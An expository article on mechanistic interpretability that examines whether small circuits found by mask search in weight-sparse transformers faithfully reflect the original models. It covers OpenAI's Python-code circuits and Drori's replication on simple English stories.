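# Are the small circuits found in weight-sparse transformers faithful, or made by the mask?

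## Circuits, masks and the meaning of faithfulness

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the individual parts of a neural network compute its outputs. Much of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and much of it looks for circuits. A circuit is a small set of parts that together carry out one recognisable task, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. In an ordinary transformer, circuits tend to be large and hard to separate from the rest of the network. To find simpler ones, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which nearly all the connections have a strength of exactly zero, then searched for the few parts sufficient for each task. Some of the circuits are small enough to draw on one page. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may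 be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the procedure on English sentences and concluded that it can return small, readable circuits that misrepresent how the model works.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a score for every token that might come next. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and the model carries one such list per position from the first layer to the last. The list is the residual stream; each entry in it is a channel. Layers add to the stream and never overwrite it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer i as

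r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(i) the output of its MLP block. What reaches the end is therefore a sum of many contributions, and some of them can cancel others.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes three short vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the information in the values comes from. If the queries and keys carry no signal, the weights are all equal and the head averages the values over the text so far.

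An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of channels, passes the sum through a nonlinear function that maps negative values to roughly zero, and adds multiples of the result to the stream.

A normalization step, usually called layernorm, rescales the stream before each block and again before the logits. Gao and colleagues' models use a variant called RMSNorm, which divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries, so only their relative sizes survive. Pruning one entry can therefore change the rescaled values of the others. For example, a stream with the two entries 3 and 4 comes out as about 0.85 and 1.13. Setting the 4 to zero makes the 3 come out as about 1.41.

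### Nodes, edges and sparse weights

A network's weights are the strengths of its connections. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input.

In a weight-sparse model, most entries of the weight matrices are exactly zero. After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero, which leaves about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. They define a node as one neuron, one attention channel (a single entry of a query, key or value), or one read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The smallest MLP circuit, a single neuron that reads one channel and writes one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

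Weight-sparse models are appealing because each neuron has only a handful of connections, which a person can follow. A neuron in a dense model connects to every channel, so a diagram of its connections is unreadable. But a sparse model still has thousands of neurons, and researchers have to find the ones that matter for a given task. They do this in a separate step after training, which is where doubts about faithfulness arise.

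### How a mask is learned

A mask is a list of on/off switches, one per node. Trying every combination is hopeless (a thousand nodes already have about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of size ten), so the search uses gradient descent, the same method that trains networks in the first place:

1. Every node gets one adjustable number, τ.
2. A step function turns τ into a switch: 1 if τ is above zero, 0 otherwise. At 1 the node computes as usual. At 0 a fixed replacement value takes its place, on every prompt and at every position.
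3. The model runs on a batch of task prompts with these switches in force. The search computes a loss, L = task loss + λk, where k is the number of nodes still on and λ is a price per node.
4. An optimizer nudges every τ in the direction that lowers L. There is an obstacle here, since a step function is flat on both sides of its threshold and its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The remedy is a surrogate gradient: the forward pass keeps the hard step, while the backward pass substitutes the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve.
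5. After many rounds, the nodes with their switches on are the circuit.

The surrogate is a biased approximation, but it works well as a search tool. Gao and colleagues compared it with the simpler method of ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the task loss and keeping the top ones. The learned masks were much smaller at every loss level they tried.

The search changes only the τ values, not the weights, so every node and edge of the pruned model exists in the original with the same strength. In that limited sense, whatever the search finds was already in the original model. But a node that stays on now receives input from a network in which nearly everything else is off, so its activation can change completely.

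Task loss here is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and about 0.69 when it is 50%. L does not depend on the original model's answers or its internal activations. With λ at 0.001, dropping a node improves the search objective if the task loss rises by less than 0.001. The improvement is even larger if the task loss falls, however heavily the original model relies on that node. Where the original model gets a prompt wrong, a mask that gets it right scores better than one that reproduces the mistake.

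A search could instead aim for a circuit that resembles the original model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, score circuits by the KL divergence (a measure of the distance between two probability distributions) from the original model's output to the circuit's. This score rewards a circuit for matching the original even on prompts that the original gets wrong, but it still compares only outputs.

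### What goes in place of a missing node

Ablating a node, or switching it off, means replacing its activation with another number. The three common choices are zero (zero ablation), the node's average activation over some body of text (mean ablation), and its activation on a different input (resample ablation).

Zero ablation is the easiest to implement but the hardest to justify, because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. The mean is at least typical in size, though the node may never take that value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation uses the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of different activations. Suppose a node outputs +2 on questions and −2 on statements, which occur equally often, and a later neuron outputs the amount by which this value exceeds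 1, or 0 if it doesn't. On real inputs, the later neuron outputs 1 for questions and 0 for statements, for an average of 0.5. Mean ablation sets the node to 0, so the later neuron always outputs 0. Resample ablation, averaged over many runs, recovers the 0.5.

All three change the inputs to the remaining nodes while leaving the circuit's wiring fixed. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion.

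### Sufficient, necessary, complete

Ablating nodes lets us test a circuit in two ways. The circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and necessary if the model fails when only the circuit is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that tests of these two properties are not symmetric. If either of two nodes can produce the answer alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, whereas if the answer needs both nodes to be active, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

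Duplication is common in real models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to decide which of two people in a sentence receives something. The logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, was 3.56 for the whole model, and their circuit came within 0.46 (13%) of that. But when they knocked out the most important attention heads, other heads took over the same function. A circuit without those backups could come just as close to the model's score and still leave out machinery that the model has. So they also required completeness, meaning that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimality, meaning that every part of the circuit matters.

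Later work has mostly settled on a ratio. With m for the task measure, usually the logit difference, and "empty" for the model with every node ablated,

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)).

If the original model has a logit difference of 4.0, the pruned model 3.6 and the empty one 0, the circuit scores 0.9. Arora and colleagues pair this with a completeness score that has the same denominator but puts the model *without* the circuit in the numerator. If the original still manages a logit difference of 0.4 after the circuit is gone, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. (The name is confusing, since lower is better. The number says how much of the task the rest of the model can do alone, so in practice it is a test of necessity.)

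Faithfulness defined this way can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a score of 3.48, which means that the circuit separated two readings of a sentence far more sharply than the full model did. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out nodes that push against the right answer. If the helpful nodes contribute +6 and the opposing ones −2, the full model has a logit difference of 4, and a circuit with only the helpful nodes scores 1.5. That circuit performs the task better than the full model but is a worse description of it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that researchers were using "faithfulness" to judge both performance and description. Their benchmark for interpretability methods, *MIB*, therefore splits it into two measures, one that rewards high task performance and one that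 penalises any distance from 1, above or below. The masking loss above, like the first measure, rewards performance rather than closeness to the full model.

Penalising the distance helps, but comparing outputs can still lead to the wrong choice of circuit. Geng and colleagues took published circuits, swapped some of their components for ones outside the circuit while keeping the size fixed, and ranked the results by two measures: how close the output distributions were, and how often the circuit's answer matched the original model's on fresh prompts. In all fourteen tasks, the two measures ranked some pairs in opposite orders. Among circuits found by four real search methods in pretrained language models, the closeness score ranked the circuit with the worse answer match higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. When they fed selected signals from the intact model back into 100 of the reversed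 pairs, 96 switched to the right order, which is decent evidence that context distortion partly caused the reversals. Because both measures compare outputs, the experiment shows that output scores can disagree about which circuit is better, but not which circuit, if either, works the way the model does.

### Two things "faithful" can mean

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, name the two ideas. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation goes through the same internal steps as the model. They define it as a matter of degree, by comparing intermediate activations layer by layer. People want explanatory faithfulness from a circuit, but every score in the previous section measures behavioural faithfulness.

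The two can differ completely, as a made-up case about subject–verb agreement shows. The mask search uses short prompts such as "The parent", which should continue with "is", and "The parents", which should continue with "are". One rule that works is to match the verb's number to the subject, and another is to match it to the latest noun. The subject is the latest noun in all these prompts, so both rules always give the same answer.

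Suppose the original model contains twenty nodes that follow the subject rule, five nodes that track the latest noun for some other purpose, and a third group that cancels those five nodes' effect on the verb. Each group contributes 4 points of logit difference, the contributions add up, and normalization has no effect. The entries below give the logit difference in favour of "are".

| Nodes left on | "The parents" | "The parents near the car" |
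|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 | 4 − 4 + 4 = 4 |
| Latest-noun nodes only (pruned model) | 4 | −4 |
| All except the latest-noun nodes | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

The original model follows the subject rule everywhere. But the search favours smaller circuits, so it selects the five latest-noun nodes over the twenty that implement the subject rule. On the short prompts, the selected circuit has faithfulness 4/4 = 1 and completeness 0/4 = 0. These scores are perfect, and the circuit is both sufficient and necessary. However, it is a shortcut circuit, meaning that it scores well on the task by a method the original model does not use. In a faithful circuit, the nodes do the same thing in the pruned model as in the original, and the circuit accounts for the original's behaviour.

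The longer prompt exposes the shortcut because the two rules give different answers there. Testing on prompts outside the search set is therefore very useful, but it cannot fully establish that a circuit is faithful. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms, which produce the same result on every input through different steps. He adds that if two of them had to match in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. This is a reason to compare activations as well as answers.

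Olah also built a small example of the failure. He trained a second network, a transcoder, to imitate a model that computed absolute values, under pressure to keep few features active at a time. When he repeated one data point often enough in the training data, the transcoder devoted a feature to memorising the answer for that point, though the original model had no such feature. More repetition and stronger pressure towards sparsity both made this more likely. A mask search also combines narrow data with a penalty on size. It has less freedom than a transcoder because it can only select among existing weights, but how much this protects it from the same failure is an empirical question.

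It is also hard to show that a circuit is unfaithful. Activations inevitably drift somewhat when most of a network is turned off, so a changed activation value isn't enough evidence, though a change in the role it plays might be. Finding a second good circuit isn't enough either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term circuit non-uniqueness for a model in which two different circuits, possibly with few edges in common, both preserve performance on the same task. Both could be real, as with GPT-2's backup heads, or one could be an artefact, and a behavioural score would be the same either way. For someone who cares only about short prompts, the latest-noun circuit might be an acceptable summary of the model's outputs, but it wouldn't help predict the model's next answer on a longer prompt.

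Do each circuit's nodes do the same work in the original model, with everything else running, or did the mask search combine real parts of the model into a method that exists only while the rest is switched off?

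## OpenAI's circuits in sparse models of Python code

The paper that introduced the method provides some of the best evidence that a mask can recover what the original model does. Gao and colleagues reported small circuits with low task loss. They also deleted circuits from otherwise complete models, altered single nodes while the rest of the network kept running, and used one circuit to predict mistakes that the original model would make. In the abstract, they say that they validate their circuits "with considerable rigor", and they kept that wording when ICML, a large machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

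### The models

The models follow the design of GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and they process at most 256 tokens at a time. They were trained on 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive Python code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python, all generated by two larger OpenAI models.

The limit on nonzero weights applies to all the model's parameters, including the attention matrices, the biases and the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that initially represent each token). Training starts with a dense network and gradually tightens the limit, usually over the first half of the run. Gao and colleagues also restrict the activations, though more gently. At each node location, they keep the quarter of the values with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero.

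The model keeps one dense part, a table of scores for every pair of tokens. It adds the latest token's row to the final logits, so the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which. The table can't solve a task like closing a quotation, because the latest token is the same whichever mark opened the string.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to become as capable as frontier models.

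### Twenty tasks and one mask for each

Gao and colleagues wrote twenty tasks by hand, in each of which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it closes a list with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether the list contains other lists. In a third, it follows a variable name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable started out as a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs with opposite answers, and the two prompts in a quotation pair differ only in the opening mark.

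For each task, Gao and colleagues search for the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the correct token. They ablate a node by setting it to its mean activation over the pretraining text, and they use one mask for all of the task's prompts. They describe the resulting circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent".

These rules prevent the mask from supplying the answer. If the search could choose a different mask for each prompt, then whenever the answer was a single mark, it could keep a node that always favours the single mark, and otherwise keep one that always favours the double mark. The choice of mask would then determine the prediction without the nodes computing anything. Because both members of every pair share one mask and every ablated node is replaced with a constant, information about the opening mark can reach the prediction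 only through the circuit. A low task loss therefore shows that these nodes, with these weights, can compute the answer, but not whether they do so when the other nodes are running.

The search has its own settings, such as the penalty per node, the learning rate and the amount of random noise in the starting mask. Gao and colleagues tuned them separately for every combination of model and task, using an automatic tuner that ran 32 rounds of eight searches. Early rounds usually gave poor results and later rounds much better ones. Each circuit therefore comes from 256 searches. Running that many selects strongly for small circuits, which limits what small size alone can prove.

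### Sixteen times smaller

For their main comparison, Gao and colleagues took a weight-sparse model and a dense model that predicted Python equally well, and used the same kind of search to find circuits in both. At any given task loss, the weight-sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks. Weight-sparse and dense models also tend to have higher losses on the same tokens. Their losses on individual tokens correlate at 0.93, nearly as high as the 0.94 between two dense models that started from different random seeds.

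Circuit size here means the number of edges, which somewhat favours the weight-sparse model. In a dense model, a circuit with 20 channel reads and 20 neurons has 400 edges between them, because every weight is nonzero. The same 40 nodes in a weight-sparse model would have far fewer edges, because training removed most of the weights. But the weight-sparse model's advantage doesn't come only from counting edges, because *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* counts nodes instead and mostly reproduces it.

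Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of parameters fixed gives smaller circuits but worse predictions of code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions. So far this has worked only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The factor of 16 leaves open whether the smaller circuits are faithful. Dense and weight-sparse models went through the same search, so the search's ability to build new methods can't explain the gap by itself. But a weight-sparse model may yield a smaller circuit because it does the task with fewer parts, or because its parts are easier for a mask to assemble into something that works. To find out which, we have to look at particular circuits and at what their nodes do in the original model.

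### How the model closes a string

Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand in two models, which took about one researcher-day per circuit. They chose the tasks because the circuits looked simple, so these examples are favourable rather than typical.

The circuit for closing strings is the simplest. The string opens with a single token, either `("` or `('`, and the circuit has to produce the matching `")` or `')` at the end. It does this in two steps.

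1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to the double mark and another to the single mark. Together they write to two residual channels. Channel 985 becomes positive after either mark, so it records that a quotation started here. Channel 460 becomes positive after a double mark and negative after a single one, so it records which kind.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening mark, wherever it is, and copies its type to the end of the prompt, where it raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

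If we ignore the exact weights, the first step computes a sum and a difference. Let d be the output of the double-mark neuron and s the output of the single-mark neuron. Channel 985 holds d + s and channel 460 holds d − s. A double mark (d = 1, s = 0) gives 1 and 1, a single mark (d = 0, s = 1) gives 1 and −1, and any other token gives 0 and 0.

The second step works because softmax exaggerates differences between scores. If the query-key score is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at each of thirty other tokens, the mark receives e⁸ / (e⁸ + 30), or about 99% of the attention. The last token therefore receives almost exactly the mark's value.

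The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Six nodes are in the MLP block (two channel reads, two neurons and two channel writes) and six are in the attention head (two reads, a query, a key, a value and a final write). Two edges lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, two lead into the key and the value, and one leads out of the head. The query needs no edge because it is constant.

In the original model, the two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges in total, so 32 of them lead to or from nodes outside the circuit. Those other connections could change what the nodes do when the whole network is running. Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes keep their meaning across the pretraining text and some don't. The best case is the channel that the attention head writes to. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere,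 even in code unrelated to the task prompts. They say they picked this node because it was unusually clean.

### How the model counts brackets

The bracket task is harder, since the model must close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. Gao and colleagues say they are "reasonably confident" in their explanation of the bracket circuit, compared with "confident" for the string circuit. The bracket circuit has three steps.

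1. The embedding of the token `[` writes to three residual channels. A value channel in layer 2 adds them up and so becomes active at every opening bracket.
2. The attention head that owns this value channel has a query close to zero and constant keys. It therefore averages the bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and writes the average to channel 1249. More opening brackets give a higher average, which serves as a measure of nesting depth.
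3. A head in layer 4 uses channel 1249 as its query and turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. If the depth is high enough, it writes to channel 1079, which favours `]]`.

The last step depends on an attention sink, a learned number that competes with the tokens for attention. If the score at token i is sᵢ, the token's attention weight is

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sink) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)).

When the sink is much larger than the scores, the tokens together receive almost no attention and the head outputs almost nothing. For example, if the sink is 10 and ten tokens each have a score of 6, the tokens together receive about 15% of the attention. If the query doubles, each score becomes 12 and they receive about 99%. A modest change in the average can therefore turn the head on or off.

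Gao and colleagues draw this circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges, but they leave out the 283 edges that connect its six channels to the rest of the network. They also omit 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges. This diagram therefore summarizes a larger circuit, whereas the string diagram shows every node and edge.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name onto the token where the code first assigns it a value, such as `set()`. When the name appears again, a later head uses the name to find that token and copies the type forward. The explanation covers four query–key channels and three value channels, with 100 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues call this circuit only partly interpretable.

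### What they adjusted afterwards

These results depend on an adjustment made after the mask is finished. Gao and colleagues found that pruned models were often badly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities were too extreme or not extreme enough, so they fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits of each pruned model. They write that it is unclear whether this adjustment is principled in general.

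The adjustment can greatly reduce the task loss. If a pruned model favours the right mark over the wrong one by 0.2 logits on every prompt, its task loss on the two options is about 0.60. Multiplying the logits by ten lowers the loss to about 0.13, below the target, without changing any node. The scale can't turn a circuit that ignores the opening mark into one that uses it, so it doesn't undermine the claim that the circuit carries the information. But a task loss of 0.15 may be a poor measure of how strongly the circuit's nodes drive the original model's answer.

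They made two further changes by hand. The search often leaves nodes with a negligible effect on the task loss, and they removed these before interpreting a circuit. This is harmless, but the second change, to the bracket circuit, needs more care.

In the original model, the attention blocks in layers 2 and 3 both write to the depth channel, 1249. Gao and colleagues deleted layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide real complexity if researchers use it freely, so they checked whether layer 3 adds anything new. They replaced its contribution with a linear function of layer 2's and measured the loss on pretraining text. The loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. The linear function therefore recovers about 83% of layer 3's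 effect on the loss. A similar replacement for the final MLP block, which they also removed, recovers about 78%.

So layer 3 mostly repeats and amplifies the signal from layer 2. One of its heads runs essentially the same computation again, and another copies the earlier result. The simplified circuit still describes a method the original model appears to use, but it leaves out the duplicate components, as a circuit for GPT-2 would if it ignored the backup heads.

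### Tests on the original model

In the most direct test of whether the circuits are necessary, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes, and performance on the task collapsed. Removing larger circuits did slightly more damage. This rules out a circuit made of nodes that have no influence on the task in the original model, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the latest-noun nodes in the earlier made-up example would pass the same test.

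OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a blog post about the same work, claims that deleting only the string circuit's few edges causes the model to fail. This is a more specific test than deleting nodes, because it removes only the proposed route and leaves the nodes' other 32 connections in place. The post gives no figures for this result.

The explanation of the string circuit treats its query as a constant, but the original model computes the query at each token. To test this simplification, Gao and colleagues fixed the query at one value across the whole pretraining distribution, which raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting the query to zero instead raised the loss by 0.000147. Both increases are tiny, partly because most tokens in a program have nothing to do with closing a string, so their ratio is more informative than either alone. A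 constant query preserves about 82% of the benefit of having the query at all. This supports the simplification when the rest of the model is switched on, though the test covers only one of the circuit's twelve nodes.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether changing a node in a weight-sparse model would have the expected effect in a dense one. They trained four-layer versions of both together, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then shifted the value of a node that represents the type of quotation mark from double towards single, and applied the translated change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction. These results suggest that the mask picked out nodes with a real meaning. They are weaker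 evidence about edges, because the experiments change a node's value without testing how the network computes it.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

The bracket circuit is the most interesting test because it implies a particular weakness in the model. The circuit measures depth by an average, which depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets.

If a flat list has one opening bracket in ten tokens and a nested list has two, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. Adding a comment with a stray `[` before the flat list could give two opening brackets in twelve tokens. The average would rise to about 0.17, and the model should wrongly choose `]]`. Lengthening the nested list to twenty tokens, still with two opening brackets, would lower its average to 0.1, and the model should wrongly choose `]`.

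Gao and colleagues tried both attacks. A comment ending in an unmatched bracket made the model close a flat list with `]]`, though they show only one such prompt and give no success rate. In the second attack, they gave the original model nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the activation in channel 1249 shrank and the probability of the correct answer fell with it, until the model predicted `]`.

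A successful prediction of this kind is better evidence than a low task loss. The search selected the mask for low task loss, so a faithful circuit and a shortcut circuit would both have it, but the search did not select for errors on long lists in a network with every node active. Suppose, for illustration, that we start with even odds that the original model averages brackets. Low task loss leaves the odds at 1 to 1, because we would see it either way. If the model has a 90% chance of failing on long lists when it averages brackets and a 30% chance when it doesn't, seeing the failure raises the odds to 3 to 1.

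The chance of failure without averaging might be higher than it seems. A later revision of the paper adds that the attack also works on dense models of similar ability, and presents this as a sign that the weakness isn't peculiar to weight-sparse models. Dense models may well average brackets too, but small models could also do badly on long inputs for many other reasons. If the chance of failure without averaging is 60%, the odds rise only to 1.5 to 1.

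The two attacks are more convincing together, because the obvious alternatives predict different patterns of mistakes:

| How the model might choose | Stray bracket before a flat list | Very long nested list |
|---|---|---|
| Averages opening brackets over all tokens | Wrong | Wrong |
| Counts the total number of opening brackets | Wrong | Right |
| Matches each bracket with its partner | Right | Right |
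| Matches brackets, but fails on long inputs | Right | Wrong |

Only averaging predicts both mistakes. The decline in channel 1249 also fits, although this evidence is correlational. A more direct test would hold the channel at its value for a short list while the list grows, and check whether the original model outputs `]]` again.

There is a good case that the circuit for this task captures something the original model really does. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test of explanations, and they report attacks like these for only one of the twenty tasks. The evidence for the other circuits is mainly that they achieve low task loss and that removing them harms performance.

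## A replication, and a pronoun circuit without its attention pattern

Jacob Drori published *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* on the online forum LessWrong on 9 February 2026, about three months after OpenAI's paper. The study, done in the Anthropic Fellows Program, first repeats OpenAI's comparison of circuit sizes on English text, then looks for differences between the pruned model and the original in individual circuits. One of the simplest differences is in a circuit that chooses between "he" and "she". An attention head in the original model attends mostly to the person's name, while the same head in the pruned model attends equally to every word.

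### Two-layer models of simple stories

Drori trained one dense and three weight-sparse models, all with two layers, on 2 billion tokens from SimpleStories, a collection of short stories in plain English.

| Channels in the residual stream | Share of weights that are nonzero | Number of nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (dense) | All | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
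| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

These are weak language models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured a loss of 2.98 nats per token on SimpleStories for one of Drori's sparse models, in which about 98% of the weights are zero. At that loss, the model typically assigns a probability of about 5% to the correct next token. The models can still handle very simple grammar, which is all the tasks require.

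Most of the training code follows Gao and colleagues, but Drori trains two-layer models that write English, while their main models have eight layers and write Python. Drori sets ablated nodes to zero instead of using the mean activation as Gao and colleagues do, because zero usually gave smaller circuits. Drori also limits how many residual-stream channels can be active at once, and tightens the limit on nonzero weights exponentially instead of linearly. These last two changes slightly improved the loss.

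Drori also trained the sparse models together with bridges to a dense model, which OpenAI's team did only in a side experiment. This training rewards the sparse model for keeping its computation close to the dense model's. Drori never used the bridges afterwards, calls them a bad choice, and expects sparse models trained alone to give essentially the same results. That seems likely, since the mask search is the same either way, but Drori doesn't report testing it.

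### Three tasks in English

Drori searched for circuits on three tasks:

- **Pronoun matching.** The model completes a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach, he". The names are the ten most common in SimpleStories, five male and five female.
- **Indirect objects.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the final pronoun has to match the first name. This is a simplified version of the task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small.
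- **Question marks.** The model ends a short sentence from SimpleStories with a question mark or a period, as in "why do you want that key?" and "that is why I want the key."

Drori kept a question-mark sentence only if the dense model gave the correct mark a probability above 30%, and above 80% when the two marks were the only options. This filter ensures that the dense model can do the task, but not that the sparse models can.

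The task losses also differ. For indirect objects and question marks, the loss compares only the two candidate answers. For pronoun matching, it compares the correct pronoun with every token in the vocabulary, so a circuit has to make pronouns likely in general as well as choose the right one.

### Smaller circuits, with a weaker result on questions

Drori mostly replicated OpenAI's main result. On the pronoun and indirect-object tasks, he found smaller circuits in the sparse models than in the dense one at the same task loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and by a smaller margin.

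Drori counts nodes rather than edges, but the comparison is still uneven because the models have different numbers of nonzero weights and the sparse ones are much wider. If the number of nodes grows in proportion to width, the search has eight times as many nodes to choose from in the 1,024-channel model as in the dense model, and about a billion times as many possible ten-node circuits. Some of the difference in circuit size could come from this larger set of options.

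The circuits also look readable. Drori explained one circuit for each task, all from the 1,024-channel model, by following the weights from node to node and checking when each node is active. These activations come from the pruned model, so a clear explanation shows that the pruned model is understandable. To learn about the original model, we have to look at the same nodes with the rest of the model switched on.

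### How the pruned model chooses a pronoun

All the information in the pronoun circuit passes through two value nodes in layer 1, the second of the two layers. One is negative on male names. Its connections favour "she" over "he", so a negative activation favours "he". The other does the same with the genders reversed.

The circuit also includes some outputs of layer 1's MLP block, but no other circuit node feeds into them, so they are constants and can't distinguish Leo from Mia. They could, however, raise the logits of both pronouns on every prompt, which would lower a task loss that covers the whole vocabulary.

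The circuit has no query or key nodes. Drori found that in the original model, head 7 of layer 1 attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, the queries and keys are all zero, so every token gets the same attention. The pruned model still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so their average over the whole prompt contains information almost entirely about the name.

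Consider "when leo ran to the beach," and suppose that each word and the comma is one token, for a total of seven. At the comma, the head outputs

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₇v₇,

where aᵢ is the attention on token i and vᵢ is the value there. To keep the numbers simple, combine the two value nodes into one signal that is −7 on "leo", +7 on "mia" and 0 on ordinary words, with negative numbers favouring "he". If the original head puts 95% of its attention on "leo", it outputs 0.95 × −7 = −6.65. With uniform attention it outputs −7/7 = −1. Nearly all of the name's value arrives in one case and a seventh of it in the other.

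If these outputs were the difference between the two pronouns' logits, the probability of "he" over "she" would be 99.9% under focused attention and 73% under uniform attention. Yet about ten nodes are enough for a task loss near 0.05, or a probability of about 95%. Something in the pruned model must make up for the weaker signal. Layernorm is a plausible candidate because it magnifies what remains after most of the residual stream is removed.

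### Why a search would drop the attention pattern

The mask search penalizes each node it keeps, and a prompt with only one name doesn't require the head to choose between names, so the search can be expected to leave out the queries and keys. Drori's circuit does keep query and key nodes on the indirect-object task, where a uniform average would mix a male name with a female one.

The search may also have trouble recovering an attention pattern once it has lost one. An attention score sums the products of matching query and key channels. Under zero ablation, if both nodes in a pair are off, turning on just one leaves their product at zero. The task loss doesn't change, so its gradient provides no signal for turning either node back on. Gao and colleagues remark that, in retrospect, each query and its key should have shared a single switch, which would remove this obstacle.

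The pronoun head's uniform attention is suspicious because the head has a focused pattern in the original model and loses it in pruning. The first head in OpenAI's bracket circuit also averages over all the tokens, but it does so in the original model too.

### A new mechanism, or part of the old one?

Drori concludes that the circuit misses a crucial part of what the original model was doing, and that the averaging mechanism wasn't available to the original model. The attention patterns are good evidence for the first conclusion, but they don't establish the second, because that depends on what the value nodes do in the original model.

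The value nodes might be just as selective in the unpruned model as in the pruned one. Focused attention would then strengthen a signal that an average could also carry. Or the nodes might respond to many other words, and the attention pattern might keep those responses from affecting the answer. In that case, pruning could eliminate the extra responses by removing the channels that carry them, and averaging would work only after pruning.

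Suppose that in the original model the combined signal is also +14 on "beach". The head's output at the comma is then as follows, with the remaining 5% of the focused attention spread evenly over the other six tokens:

| Values in the original model | Original, focused attention | Original, uniform attention | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond only to names | −6.65 | −1 | −1 |
| Also respond to "beach" | −6.53 | +1 | −1 |

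In both rows, the original and pruned models favour "he", and their attention patterns differ in the same way. But if the values respond only to names, the circuit incompletely describes a method that the original model uses. If the values also respond to "beach", the pruned model depends on a method that would produce the wrong answer in the original.

It is also possible, and less favourable to the circuit, that other nodes carry most of the gender information in the original model and these two contribute little. As a rough test of whether circuits contain the most important nodes, Drori ranked the original model's nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was ablated, then counted how many of the top twenty or so were in the circuit. Every circuit Drori examined scored poorly, but the scores are hard to interpret because a ten-node circuit can't contain more than half of the top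 twenty. The missing nodes also often had dense activations with no obvious meaning, and Drori suspects they only keep the network's activations in their normal range.

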